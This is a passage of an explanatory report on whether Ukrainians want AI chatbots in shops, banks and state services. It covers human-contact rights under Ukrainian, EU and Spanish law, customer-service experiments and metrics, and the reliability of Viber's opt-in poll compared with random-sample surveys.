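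KIIS asked everyone to choose up to three features that mattered in an e-service. A telephone number to call if something went wrong came second, with 21%, behind short and clear explanations. Only 9% chose an online chat with consultants. People who had used e-services chose the telephone number twice as often as those who hadn't (26% against 13%), and displaced people chose it most often, at about 30%. KIIS didn't specify who would answer the call, so a voice bot would count, though most people who chose this option probably didn't have one in mind.

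### The right to reach a person

People who hold this view usually want customers and citizens to have a guaranteed way to leave the bot and reach a person. To help the woman in Lviv, that person would also need to see what she had already told the bot and have the authority to act on it.

Ukrainian law offers limited help to people who want to deal with a person. Under Article 8 of the 2010 law on personal data protection, people have a right to know how automated processing of their data works and to be protected from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. The article doesn't specify who must review such a decision or how soon. This protection covers only decisions, so it doesn't help someone who is stuck in a chat and can't get an answer. In November 2024, parliament gave a first reading to a bill that would replace the law with one closer to EU rules.

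Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has protected people from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a company or office makes solely by automated means. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. The article may well cover a refused loan, but not a bot's bad advice about opening hours.

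Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Ferrer explains in *El Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial entra en una nueva fase* that new requirements for chatbots have applied since 2 August 2026. Disclosure alone does not give customers a person to deal with.

The EU has a stronger rule for financial services. A 2023 directive requires companies that sell them remotely through tools such as chatbots to let customers deal with a person, if they ask, before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026.

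Consumers have no right across all sectors to demand a human, though a company can't make a chatbot its only contact channel, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*, written before the European Commission made its latest proposal. The Commission announced that proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, welcomed the right to a human contact person as tangible progress in a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026). The Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions on the proposal when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared the day after the announcement.

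Spain has gone further on its own. Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) allows companies to use AI in customer service, but not as the only option. Anyone using a bot must be able to ask for a person at any moment, starting from the main menu. That person has to answer in real time and give a name. Companies must meet 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, and may not cut off a customer because the wait is too long. Customers unhappy with the operator can ask for a supervisor. If a customer complains that a company broke these rules, the company has to prove that it complied.

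The law covers utilities, transport, post, large companies in other sectors and the central state administration, so it applies to most of the places in Viber's question, apart from small shops. It applies to banks only on matters that banking rules don't cover. Those rules now require banks to offer customer service through a channel that suits the customer's age, disability and digital skills. According to the law's preamble, many Spanish municipalities have no bank branch.

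In early December 2026, companies still have until 28 December to comply, according to Qué!'s *El BOE obliga a atender las llamadas de atención al cliente* (2026). Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, gives the same date and describes the adaptation period as one year, although the preamble refers to six months. It is too early to know whether Spaniards reach a person faster.

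### Cost and waiting times

Companies can reply that a guarantee like Spain's is expensive and may harm the customers who most need a person. If anyone can skip the bot, people with trivial questions will join the queue ahead of the woman with the blocked card.

Letting people skip the bot could roughly quadruple the number of enquiries that reach operators. Suppose a service gets 1,000 enquiries and its bot resolves 90% of those it handles, the share that the Ministry of Digital Transformation reports for Diia's support service. If everyone has to start with the bot, 100 enquiries reach an operator. If 34% ask for a person at once, operators get those 340 plus the 66 of the remaining 660 that the bot fails to resolve, for a total of 406.

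This is close to a worst case, because many people who would rather deal with a person will still let a bot look up a parcel. The result also depends heavily on how good the bot is. If it resolved only half of all enquiries, operators would already handle 500, and the guarantee would raise that to 670, about a third more. So if a company finds the guarantee ruinous, its bot must either be excellent, in which case fewer customers should want to avoid it, or be keeping people from reaching a human without solving their problem.

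Human agents are also slow. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers a field experiment at Alibaba with 5,940 customer service agents, about half of whom had an AI assistant. Across about 2.5 million chats, customers spent an average of 171 seconds per chat waiting for the agent to reply, and agents spent 105 seconds typing. Diia's AI consultant replies in seconds. But Alibaba's customers were even slower than the agents, and kept them waiting for 261 seconds. Someone who answers the chat between other tasks may not mind waiting for a person.

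Industry groups object to more rules in general. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, that the Commission's proposal duplicates existing law. This argument is only partly convincing on human contact, since existing rights cover only particular sectors and kinds of decision.

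Staffing is a harder problem for Ukraine than legal duplication. A regional office that can't fill its vacancies won't be able to answer within three minutes even if the law requires it, and fining the office won't give it more operators. A narrower guarantee would cost much less. It could apply only where a bot or filter has cut someone off from their money or refused them a benefit, and it could allow a delay. Under Spain's law, for example, a company may call the customer back the same working day if a supervisor can't take over within three minutes.

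## The case for judging AI services by whether they work

The largest group in Viber's poll, 37%, chose "neutral, the main thing is that it works well". A customer who wants to know where their parcel is will be content once they find out, and they have as much reason to complain about an employee who can't tell them as about a bot that can't. On this view, the provider can use either staff or software, as long as customers get what they came for.

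People who judge AI services by whether they work can accept a bot for parcels and refuse one for mortgages, and they can change their minds as the programs improve. They also compare bots with ordinary customer service, which is often poor. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports an experiment on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao in August 2024, in which human agents handled nearly all the chats. After 43% of chats, the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and customers who left a rating gave an average of 3.57 out of 5. It is easier for a bot to match that service than to match the helpful clerk people may picture when they say they prefer a person.

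It is hard to know whether a service worked. If a bot wrongly tells a displaced woman that she isn't entitled to a payment, she may believe it and say the service worked well. A clerk can make the same mistake, but a bot may repeat it to everyone who asks. Somebody therefore has to check the results, and at present the companies and ministries that run the bots do most of this.

### How companies measure service

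Companies mostly look at whether the service solved the problem, whether the customer came back about it, how often staff had to take over, and how satisfied people were. Customers care most about whether the problem was solved, but a company can rarely observe this. It may ask them, or assume the problem was solved if it hears nothing more.

Repeat contacts are a more reliable sign. Alibaba counts how many customers return with the same issue within a few days, whatever they thought of the conversation. The count misses people who gave up, went to a branch or moved to another bank.

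Transfers to staff are easy to count and closely tied to cost. Managers often use the reverse figure, "containment", the share of bot conversations that end without an employee. "Deflection" similarly measures how many enquiries the company keeps away from its staff. CX Foundation (2026) warns that customer service teams put too much weight on both measures, and that service suffers when raising them becomes the strategy.

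Suppose a bank's bot has 1,000 conversations. It solves 600 problems and passes 250 customers to staff, and the other 150 give up. Containment, the share of conversations that never reach staff, is 75%. The bank then moves "speak to an employee" two menus deeper. The bot still solves 600 problems, but only 100 customers reach staff and 300 give up, so containment rises to 90%. The 90% figure for Diia's support service could also include people who gave up.

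Satisfaction scores might not reveal this. If the rating form appears at the end of the chat, people who close the window in frustration never see it, and the average score may even rise. Few customers fill in these forms; in Alibaba's two experiments, they rated about one chat in six. Speed is ambiguous too, because a two-minute chat may have ended with an answer or with the customer losing patience.

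In 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, planned to cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank insisted that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but then had to concede that calls were rising, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Managers had turned to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The bank apologised to the employees and called its assessment an error, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while other calls increased, but the bank needed to know the total number of calls before deciding how many people to employ.

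### What Ukrainians told Gradus

The research company Gradus asked Ukrainians about bots they had used. Gradus's *85% of Ukrainians use AI, only 6% pay for it* (2026) covers 1,000 people aged 18 to 60 in cities of more than 50,000 people, outside the occupied territories and active combat zones. They filled in a questionnaire in Gradus's app on 23 and 24 March 2026. The table gives the base of each figure, which is the group it is a share of.

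| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had dealt with a business's chatbot or AI assistant | 72% | All respondents |
| Viewed this kind of contact positively | Half | Unclear: all respondents, or the 72% |
| Disapproved and preferred a person | A third | Unclear, as above |
| Rated their latest contact positively | 67% | Probably the 72% |
| Rated it positively, ages 25–34 | 85% | Probably those in this age group who had dealt with a bot |
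| Use AI tools constantly or from time to time | 85% | All respondents |
| Use only free versions | 79% | Probably all respondents |
| Have paid AI tools | 6% | Probably all respondents |
| Paid for AI in the past but stopped | 8% | Probably all respondents |

Gradus writes that "half of them" viewed the contact positively, just after giving the 72%, but its heading refers to half of Ukrainians. If "them" means the 72%, 36% of all respondents were positive and 24% preferred a person. Either way, the positive share is at least twice Viber's 16%, though Gradus asked about bots that businesses already use, while Viber asked about introducing AI into services more widely.

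Gradus reports that "67% of respondents" were pleased with their latest contact with a bot, but people who have never dealt with one couldn't have rated it. If 67% of the whole sample had been pleased, that would be 93% of those with any experience, which is hard to reconcile with a third disapproving. The figure is more likely 67% of the 72% who have dealt with a bot, or about 48% of everyone. The 79% and the 6% add up to the 85% who use AI, which suggests that all three percentages have the same base.

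If Gradus calculated its figures for people's general view and their latest contact from the same group, at least 17% of those who had dealt with a bot were happy with the last one but not positive about such bots overall. Some were probably neutral, since Gradus also mentions neutral attitudes. Others may have asked an easy question last time but had a harder one in mind when giving their general view. For example, a bot that tells a customer her parcel is in Poltava has worked, but she has learned little about how it would handle a broken parcel.

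Respondents found AI most useful for quick answers, tracking orders and services, choosing goods, and solving technical problems. They trusted it much less with financial operations, personal data, complaints, and unusual problems. Gradus gives no percentages for these tasks, so the size of the gap is unclear.

Respondents seem to consider both how likely the bot is to get a task wrong and what happens if it does, so the split doesn't simply follow difficulty. Moving money between two accounts is trivial for software, and Ukrainians let banking apps do it every day, while recommending headphones is quite hard. But a poor pair of headphones costs little and can be returned, whereas a payment to the wrong account may be lost. Visa (2026) found a similar reluctance to let an AI agent make payments. People can also check some results at once, such as whether the router works after they follow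 the bot's advice. With a complaint, the customer may wait weeks to find out whether anyone has acted on it.

Younger people were more often positive or neutral about bots, and they used AI much more. According to Pro Ukraine Magazine's *79% of Ukrainian users ignore premium subscriptions*, 33% of Gradus's respondents used AI constantly, 52% did so occasionally and 15% not at all. Constant use fell from 60% at ages 18–24 to 40% at 25–34, 31% at 35–44, 26% at 45–54 and 18% at 55–60. Practice may have made younger people better at getting answers from a bot, but they may also bring it easier problems, such as a late delivery rather than a disputed pension. Gradus's figures can't separate these two explanations for their attitudes.

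### Bots that replace staff

A survey can't show whether a person would have solved the same problems better. To find out, a company has to give similar enquiries to bots and to people, as Alibaba did in an August 2024 experiment with 647 Taobao workers and 680,676 chats. It randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, while the other 345 kept answering everything themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent.

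On those chats, the AI cut the average length by 16.8%. Repeat contacts didn't change measurably, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. The average covers very different conversations, because the agent finished only 35% of its chats alone, even though Alibaba had picked enquiries it was supposed to manage. The researchers compared each kind of chat with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

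| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software called in a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

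These comparisons are less certain than the overall result. The researchers matched chats on things they could observe, such as the type of issue and the customer's history, but a customer who lost patience with the AI might have been hard to please anyway.

When the AI worked alone, it took about a third as long as the staff and customers came back no more often, yet they rated it almost a full point lower. The researchers attributed the lower rating to how the AI communicated. The AI did about as well as the staff if the measure is whether the parcel gets found, but much worse if it is whether the customer leaves satisfied. Repeat contacts are probably the better guide for a standard enquiry, but a gap of almost a point is too big to dismiss as a matter of manners. Some of those customers may have given up, which wouldn't show in repeat contacts.

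The results also suggest that switching from the bot to a human helps less if customers can do so only once they are frustrated. Workers who took over because a problem was too hard kept up the usual quality, but those who took over after a customer had become frustrated replied more slowly, wrote less and did less to find a solution. The researchers suggest that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may also have contributed, since Alibaba seems to have paid for AI-eligible chats by volume, without the quality bonus it applied to others.

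The AI also had a small effect on chats it wasn't used in. Workers who supervised it finished these chats 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. This gives some support to the companies' argument that bots leave staff more time for difficult cases.

These results are for the AI programs of 2024, which have improved a great deal since. More recently, in *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales bot called Javo on 20 websites that already had staff answering live chat. The sites included hotels, holiday rentals, furniture shops and beauty brands, with 59 employees between them. From May to September 2026, they randomly offered visitors a chat with either the bot or an employee.

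Among visitors who started a chat during staffed hours, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. Given the margin of error, the bot could have done anywhere from 5% worse to 6% better. Customers rated the two almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. A conversation cost 6 cents with the bot and $3.40 with an employee. Javo introduced itself as AI and still did about as well as employees, whereas in the 2019 loan experiment disclosure sharply reduced a bot's sales.

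The study has several limitations. Tannenbaum runs the company that makes Javo, and he does not claim that the study was registered in advance or had an independent statistical review. He gives the largest shortfall he would accept as 10% in one place and 7% in another, although the bot's worst plausible result is within both limits. Visitors also decided whether to open the chat after seeing who was offering it, so the two groups may have differed. Selling is also an easier test than handling disputed charges, because someone choosing a sofa wants the conversation to succeed, while someone disputing a charge may already be upset.

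A bot can also answer customers when a company has no staff available. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a large cross-border shopping platform in September and October 2023. When about 44,600 customers asked questions before buying, the platform randomly gave some of them an AI chatbot and sent the others an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, and neither return rates nor ratings got worse. Three of the researchers had worked for the platform, either as an employee or as a consultant. Their result is the closest match to the wartime argument for bots in Ukraine.

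The evidence on money is less encouraging, though older. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined calls from a Chinese online lender to people who had missed a payment. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to be called by an AI for the first five days and by people after that, and others to be called by people throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had collected less than the human callers, by an amount equal to 12% of the overdue balance. After people took over, the gap shrank to 0.8% by the thirtieth day, but it had barely shrunk further a year later. Borrowers were less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promises they made to it. The lender was upgrading this AI in 2021, so the results are weak evidence of what a bot could do now.

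Judging a service by whether it works requires deciding whom it should work for. The lender would call its AI debt collector a failure if borrowers found it easier to ignore, but some borrowers might prefer it until they were charged late fees. In ordinary customer service, the interests of the two sides overlap more, but a company could still rate a bot highly for talking people out of refunds when its customers would rate it badly.

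### AI that assists staff

A company can instead give the AI to its employees, so that the customer still deals with a person. *Generative AI in Action* reports on an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. Workers could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Alibaba gave about half of the workers, chosen at random, access to the assistant for four weeks in early 2024 and compared them with the rest.

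Access to the suggestions shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Ratings rose by 0.04 points, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. Customers came back about the same problem as often as before. The effects were small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats.

Weaker workers gained the most. Among the fifth of workers with the best ratings beforehand, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. These workers served several customers at once, and the records suggest that the tool led them to spend longer away from each chat. All the workers had been in the job for less than a year, so it isn't clear that long-serving workers would react the same way.

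Other assistants have done better. Fang and colleagues report that satisfaction rose by 5.2% when the shopping platform gave its English-speaking staff in the Philippines live AI translation for customers who wrote in other languages. They also cite an earlier study of customer support that found a productivity gain of about 15%.

In Alibaba's experiments, ratings rose slightly when AI assisted workers and fell when it replaced them. The enquiries and workers differed, so the two results can't be compared directly. But customers who are neutral about AI and those who prefer people could both be content with a clerk who uses a good AI assistant, and they may never know it is there. Employers have more to gain from replacing clerks, since saving six seconds per chat won't cut the wage bill much.

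### Why Klarna went back to hiring people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, became the best-known example of replacing human agents with AI. In 2024 it said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, a figure it later raised to 853. Its service costs fell from 32 cents per transaction in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025, according to CX Dive.

In 2025, however, Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). CX Dive reported that customers had complained of generic answers and of a bot that couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction hadn't dropped and was about the same as for human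 agents.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers have a simple question, and their average rating rises from 4.4 to 4.5 because the bot answers at once. The other five have a difficult problem, and their average falls from 4 to 2. The overall average stays at about 4.4, so a company that watches only this number will miss the five customers it has failed, who may well have the most money at stake.

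Klarna kept its assistant, and accounts differ on whether staff lost their jobs. CX Dive quotes an observer who said that Klarna laid off experienced representatives, while Siemiatkowski has said that nobody lost their job, because the company cut outsourcing and didn't replace people who left. The saving is not necessarily due to the assistant alone, because cost per transaction also falls if fewer shoppers need help. Bussewitz describes other companies that have rehired people after disappointing results from AI, but says it is hard to know how common this is.

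### The AI people choose and the AI they are given

Many people who use AI willingly have little enthusiasm for it at the bank. Viber's figures imply that some of the 34% who were rather negative use AI themselves. The business research firm Gartner (2026) found the same pattern when it surveyed 3,566 customers, including people who deal with suppliers for their work, in February and March 2026. They were about three times as likely to take a customer service problem to an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as to the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022.

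This doesn't mean the outside tools solved three times as many problems. Someone with a faulty washing machine can ask ChatGPT what the error code means and have it draft a complaint, but she still has to send the complaint to the shop. ChatGPT normally can't see her order or approve a refund. Some customers in Gartner's results may have used both an outside tool and the company's bot, and others may have dealt with companies that had no bot. Gartner also advises companies on customer service, and it used the results to recommend that they redesign theirs.

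Still, the gap is large, and quality alone may not explain it. A shop's bot and ChatGPT can run on much the same language model, but the shop limits what its bot may discuss or offer. ChatGPT will explain how to contest a delivery charge, while a shop has little reason to have its bot offer this information. Customers may reasonably suspect that the bot is there to save the shop money. The owner of an outside tool also has commercial interests, but it gains nothing when a customer drops a claim against the shop.

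People also have more alternatives when they choose the AI themselves. Someone who gets a poor answer from ChatGPT about a rash can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or call a doctor, but a customer whose bank's bot gives a poor answer about a blocked card still needs the bank to unblock it. The bot may also have replaced an employee who used to answer the phone, while AI search has usually replaced only a list of links.

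This freedom affects how good each kind of AI appears. People keep using ChatGPT for tasks where it helps and stop where it doesn't, so they mostly use it for things it does well. A company bot handles everyone who contacts the company, including people with problems it can't solve. Even if the two programs were equally capable, ChatGPT would have happier users.

Gartner found that customers expected to be able to reach a human agent when a company used AI in its customer service, but 58% of those who used generative AI had used it to complete a task for them. In a separate Gartner survey of 1,303 senior managers, only 24% of those in charge of customer service could show a positive financial return from AI.

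Another Gartner survey suggests that some people dislike companies' use of AI more broadly. In October 2025, Gartner (2026) asked 1,539 American consumers about brands that use generative AI in messages, advertising and other content for the public. Half said they would rather give their business to brands that don't. But a person could object to AI-written adverts and still be happy for a bot to track her parcel.

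Companies could learn more about their bots by making them optional. A bank that is confident in its bot can keep its phone number as easy to find as before, answer calls just as quickly, and see which problems people take to each. If customers use the bot to check balances but call about blocked cards, the bank will know where the bot works well enough for them. Having to hide the number to keep people in the chat would suggest that they would rather call.

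## Whether the figures hold for Ukrainians as a whole

In Viber's poll, 34% of respondents were rather negative about bots in shops, banks and state services. The share among all Ukrainians could be different, depending on who the respondents were. Viber hasn't published details about them, but its other polls give a fair idea of who they were.

### How Viber finds its respondents

Viber usually polls people online and anonymously, often in its official Ukrainian channel (a feed that app users can follow). Its polls have drawn from almost 2,000 to more than 36,000 answers. Its earlier survey about AI, an anonymous online questionnaire of 18 September 2025, drew over 6,000, according to UNN's *Almost 60% of Ukrainians already use artificial intelligence*. No source states how Viber ran the November 2026 poll, but its other polls suggest that this one was also opt-in.

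A poll like this leaves out several groups of Ukrainians. About 7% of adults in government-controlled Ukraine never use the internet, according to the KIIS survey for UNDP. Many who do go online don't use Viber, and about four in ten of the respondents Gradus asked about messengers didn't. Only some Viber users follow the company's channel, and only some of those will answer a question about bots.

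The poll may also include people outside the group it was meant to cover. Ukrainians living abroad can answer a question posted in a channel, and an anonymous form provides no way to check where respondents live or how old they are.

Viber's respondents may not be much younger than Ukrainian adults as a whole, though. More than half of the respondents to its late-2025 poll on news were under 45, dev.ua reported, and roughly 48% of Ukrainian adults are 45 or younger. (The 48% is a rough calculation from two other surveys: about 59% of people aged 18 to 65 are 45 or younger, and 19% of adults are over 65.) "More than half" could mean 52% or 70%, so the skew may be slight or serious. Even if Viber polled the right share of people over 70, they would not be typical of their age group, because all of them would be online and a third of Ukrainians over 70 are not.

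The number of answers does little to show whether the figures hold for Ukrainians as a whole. With a random sample of 2,000 people, Viber's 34% would be accurate to within about two points, and with 36,000 people, to within half a point. These margins cover only the chance error in random sampling, and Viber did not choose its respondents at random.

### How many Ukrainians use AI

Nobody seems to have put Viber's question about bots to a probability sample, one drawn at random so that each person has a known chance of being picked. But several organisations have asked whether people use AI, and their results can help check whether Viber's respondents resemble Ukrainians as a whole. In the November poll, 27% or 28% did not use AI, compared with 63% in a KIIS telephone survey in January 2026.

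According to Komersant Ukrainian's *27% of Ukrainians regularly use AI, according to a KMIS poll*, KIIS called randomly generated mobile numbers from 23 to 29 January and interviewed 1,003 adults in government-controlled territory, including people displaced within the country. The survey excluded people in occupied areas and those who had gone abroad since the full-scale invasion. KIIS puts the margin of error at no more than 4.1 points and warns that the war adds some systematic error.

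Viber's November question offered only one option for people who don't use AI. Its 2025 poll had more detailed answers, which line up well with those in Kravchenko (2026), in *Survey: 90% of Ukrainians know about artificial intelligence*, a report on the KIIS results:

| Answer | Viber, September 2025 | KIIS, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 25% | 27% |
| Use it less often | 33% | 10% |
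| Tried it but don't use it | 9% | 12% |
| Know about it but have never used it | 21% | 41% |
| Don't know what it is | 12% | 10% |

The share of regular users is almost the same in both polls, and the shares of people who gave up on AI and people who don't know what it is are fairly close. Nearly all the difference is in occasional users, whose share is 23 points higher in the Viber poll, and people who have never used AI, whose share is 20 points higher in the KIIS poll.

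Part of this probably comes from the questions, because the two surveys define use differently. Viber asked about "any AI tools" and named ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Someone who occasionally talks to Gemini on their phone may not think of it as AI until they see it listed. Viber also let people decide what "regularly" meant, whereas KIIS counted those who used AI at least once a week. When KIIS first asked about this in early 2025, it asked whether people personally used AI for work or personal purposes, according to *Most Ukrainians have never used artificial intelligence, survey finds*.

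A stricter idea of "use" can't explain much of the difference between the polls, though. If people who had asked ChatGPT two questions last summer told Viber "yes, but not often" and told KIIS that they didn't really use it, KIIS should have found many more people than Viber did who had tried AI and stopped. Its figure was only three points higher. So unless many people forgot that they had ever used AI, Viber's sample probably included too few people who never had.

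A sample with too many younger people or residents of large cities will include too many AI users. KIIS found that 58% of people aged 18 to 29 used AI regularly, compared with 36% at ages 30 to 44, 25% at 45 to 59, and 9% at 60 and over. The share was 37% in cities of more than half a million people and 18% in villages and small towns.

*96% of Ukrainians Now Have Digital Skills* (Digital State UA, 2025) reports that the government's 2025 digital skills study put AI use at 42% of adults. The Ministry of Digital Transformation initiated the study, and the summary doesn't give the number of respondents or how the researchers found them. It also isn't clear what counted as use. The summary refers once to using AI tools and once to "actively" using them, while Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, said that people used them "on an ongoing basis", as quoted in UNN's *In Ukraine, 42% of adults and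 70% of teenagers use AI*. Fedorov also said that half of adults had made at least one decision based on what an AI told them. That is more than 42%, so the study must have left some people who had used AI out of its count, which suggests that it counted only fairly regular users. If so, the figure should be compared with KIIS's 27% of regular users, which is 15 points lower. If the 42% includes occasional users, it is only five points above KIIS's 37%, a gap that chance could largely explain.

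The media watchdog Detector Media commissioned face-to-face interviews in December 2025 with 1,612 people aged 18 to 65, in a sample that matched the population by age, sex, region and size of settlement. Naumova (2026), in *Індекс медіаграмотності українців*, reports that 12% of the group with the lowest media literacy (31% of the sample) used AI, compared with 78% of the middle group (60%) and 94% of the top group (9%). That is about 59% of the whole sample, almost the same as Viber's 58% three months earlier.

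The age limit accounts for some of the gap with KIIS. If one in ten people over 65 used AI, adding them would bring Detector Media's figure down to about 50% of all adults. That is still 13 points above KIIS's 37%, too large a difference to be chance. Detector Media's interviewers also didn't depend on people being online, so KIIS's figure may be too low.

Other surveys covered narrower groups. One for the Ukrainian news and analysis site Слово і діло found that 64% of people who work or study used AI, according to 24 Канал's *Чоловіки чи жінки* (2026). That base leaves out most pensioners. In order of size, the estimates are:

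| Survey | Respondents | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradus, March 2026 | Ages 18–60 in larger cities, through an app | 85% |
| Viber, November 2026 | Probably people who saw the question in Viber | 72–73% |
| Слово і діло, July 2026 | People who work or study | 64% |
| Detector Media, December 2025 | Ages 18–65, face to face | about 59% |
| Viber, September 2025 | Anonymous, online | 58% |
| Digital skills study, 2025 | Adults, method not given | 42% |
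| KIIS, January 2026 | Adults, by telephone | 37% |

AI use was also growing during these months, so the later surveys should show somewhat higher figures. But the highest figure comes from a survey that excluded villagers and everyone over 60, and the lowest from one that included both groups. Viber's November respondents look more like the people surveyed in the upper half of the table than like the adult population.

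### What 6,000 answers are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that shows why a big poll can still be far off. It splits the error of any survey, meaning the gap between the survey's figure and the true one, into three parts:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The first part, ρ, is the correlation between answering the survey and having the trait being measured, here AI use. The calculation covers every adult in the country, each of whom gets a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't, and another 1 or 0 for whether they use AI. If AI users are as likely to answer as everyone else, ρ is zero and so is the error.

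The second part depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample. N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who answered. The third part, σ, is the trait's standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no trait that a share p of people have, it is √(p × (1 − p)). If everybody used AI, σ would be zero and even the most skewed sample would give the right answer.

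Viber's 2025 poll had about 6,000 answers and found that 58% used AI. Ukraine has not held a census since 2001 and millions of people have left, so the number of adults is uncertain, but 25 million is a reasonable assumption. If KIIS's 37% is the true share of users, then:

- the error is 58% − 37% = 21 points, or 0.21
- √((25,000,000 − 6,000) / 6,000) is about 64.5
- σ is √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 0.483
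- ρ is therefore 0.21 / (64.5 × 0.483), or about 0.007

A correlation of 0.007 corresponds to about 3.8 in every 10,000 AI users answering the poll, compared with 1.6 in every 10,000 non-users. Users were thus a little over twice as likely to take part, which is plausible for an online poll about AI. The correlation is still very small because almost no one in the country, user or not, answered the poll, so nearly everyone has a 0 in the first column.

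A random sample of m people typically misses the true share by about σ/√m, which matches the poll's error of 0.21 when m is about 5.3. On the question of how many Ukrainians use AI, Viber's 6,000 answers were therefore about as accurate as calling five people at random. Using an estimate of 20 or 30 million adults would change ρ slightly, but the equivalent random sample would still be five people.

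More answers collected the same way wouldn't have helped. If 36,000 people had taken part and AI users were still a little over twice as likely to do so, the poll would again have shown 58%, and a smaller margin of error would have made that figure look more reliable.

The comparison with five interviews assumes that the true share was 37% and that the whole gap comes from the sample, but some of it comes from the different definitions of use. If the true share was 50%, as the adjusted Detector Media figure suggests, Viber was off by eight points and its poll was worth about 40 interviews. For regular use, where Viber had 25% and KIIS 27%, the same calculation gives almost 500. That number is very uncertain, because the two-point gap is well within KIIS's margin of error and Viber's respondents may have meant something else by "regularly".

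A poll can therefore be more accurate on one question than on another. Viber's respondents could be very unrepresentative in how often they have tried ChatGPT but still fairly typical in how they feel about bank bots. Without a trustworthy figure for how Ukrainians as a whole feel about bank bots, nobody can calculate ρ for that question.

### Why an opt-in poll may still be useful

People who defend opt-in polls can point out that telephone polls lose most of their sample too. KIIS estimates that 99% of adults have a mobile phone, but they still have to answer when it calls. In Viber's September 2026 poll on calls from strangers, only 29% said they usually answered unknown numbers (Соколенко, 2026, *Кожен третій українець отримує дзвінки з невідомих номерів*). This poll was also opt-in, so anyone who uses the figure against KIIS has to trust Viber's method to some extent. Still, most Ukrainians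 are unlikely to be happy to take calls from strangers, since many come from advertisers and fraudsters.

People who answer calls from unknown numbers may well differ from those who don't. They might be older or have more time. KIIS would miss people who ignore such calls because they handle everything in apps, and those people are likely to use AI. This could be one reason why KIIS's figure of 37% is lower than the face-to-face figure.

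KIIS corrects for some of this by weighting, or counting answers from under-represented groups a little more heavily. In its UNDP survey, it matched respondents to the population by region, type of settlement, sex and age. Weighting can correct the proportion of 30-year-olds in the sample, but not for differences between those who answered the phone and those who didn't. KIIS also relied on voter numbers from 2019 and population statistics from the start of 2021. If the people who have left the country since then were younger than those who stayed, the weights count young people too heavily, and true AI use would be even lower than KIIS found and further from Viber's results.

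Anonymity is another advantage of Viber's method. On the phone, some people might be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they have never heard of ChatGPT, or that they ask it about their health. Questions about bots would be a particular problem, because some people would probably say they mind dealing with a machine instead of a person just to be polite to the interviewer.

The best argument for the poll is that a skewed sample distorts only the answers connected with the skew. If Viber asked its followers for their blood type, the result would be about right for the whole country. Attitudes to bots are presumably more like AI use than blood type in this respect, but how strongly they are connected with the skew is unknown. The stronger the connection, the less the 34% can be trusted.

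An opt-in poll is sensible for some purposes, such as finding out whether Viber's most engaged users would welcome more bots in the app. But a headline is misleading if it presents those users' answers as the views of Ukrainians in general.

### What a different mix would do to the 34%

The effect on the 34% depends on whether AI users and non-users feel differently about service bots. Viber hasn't published the two groups' answers separately, so the table below uses invented percentages to illustrate the possibilities. Those in the first two columns were chosen so that Viber's mix of respondents would give about 34% each time. The last column applies KIIS's share of non-users to the same percentages.

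| Negative among non-users (invented) | Negative among users (invented) | Total with 27% non-users, as in Viber's poll | Total with 63% non-users, as in KIIS's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 34% | 47% |
| 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 39% | 34% | 27% |

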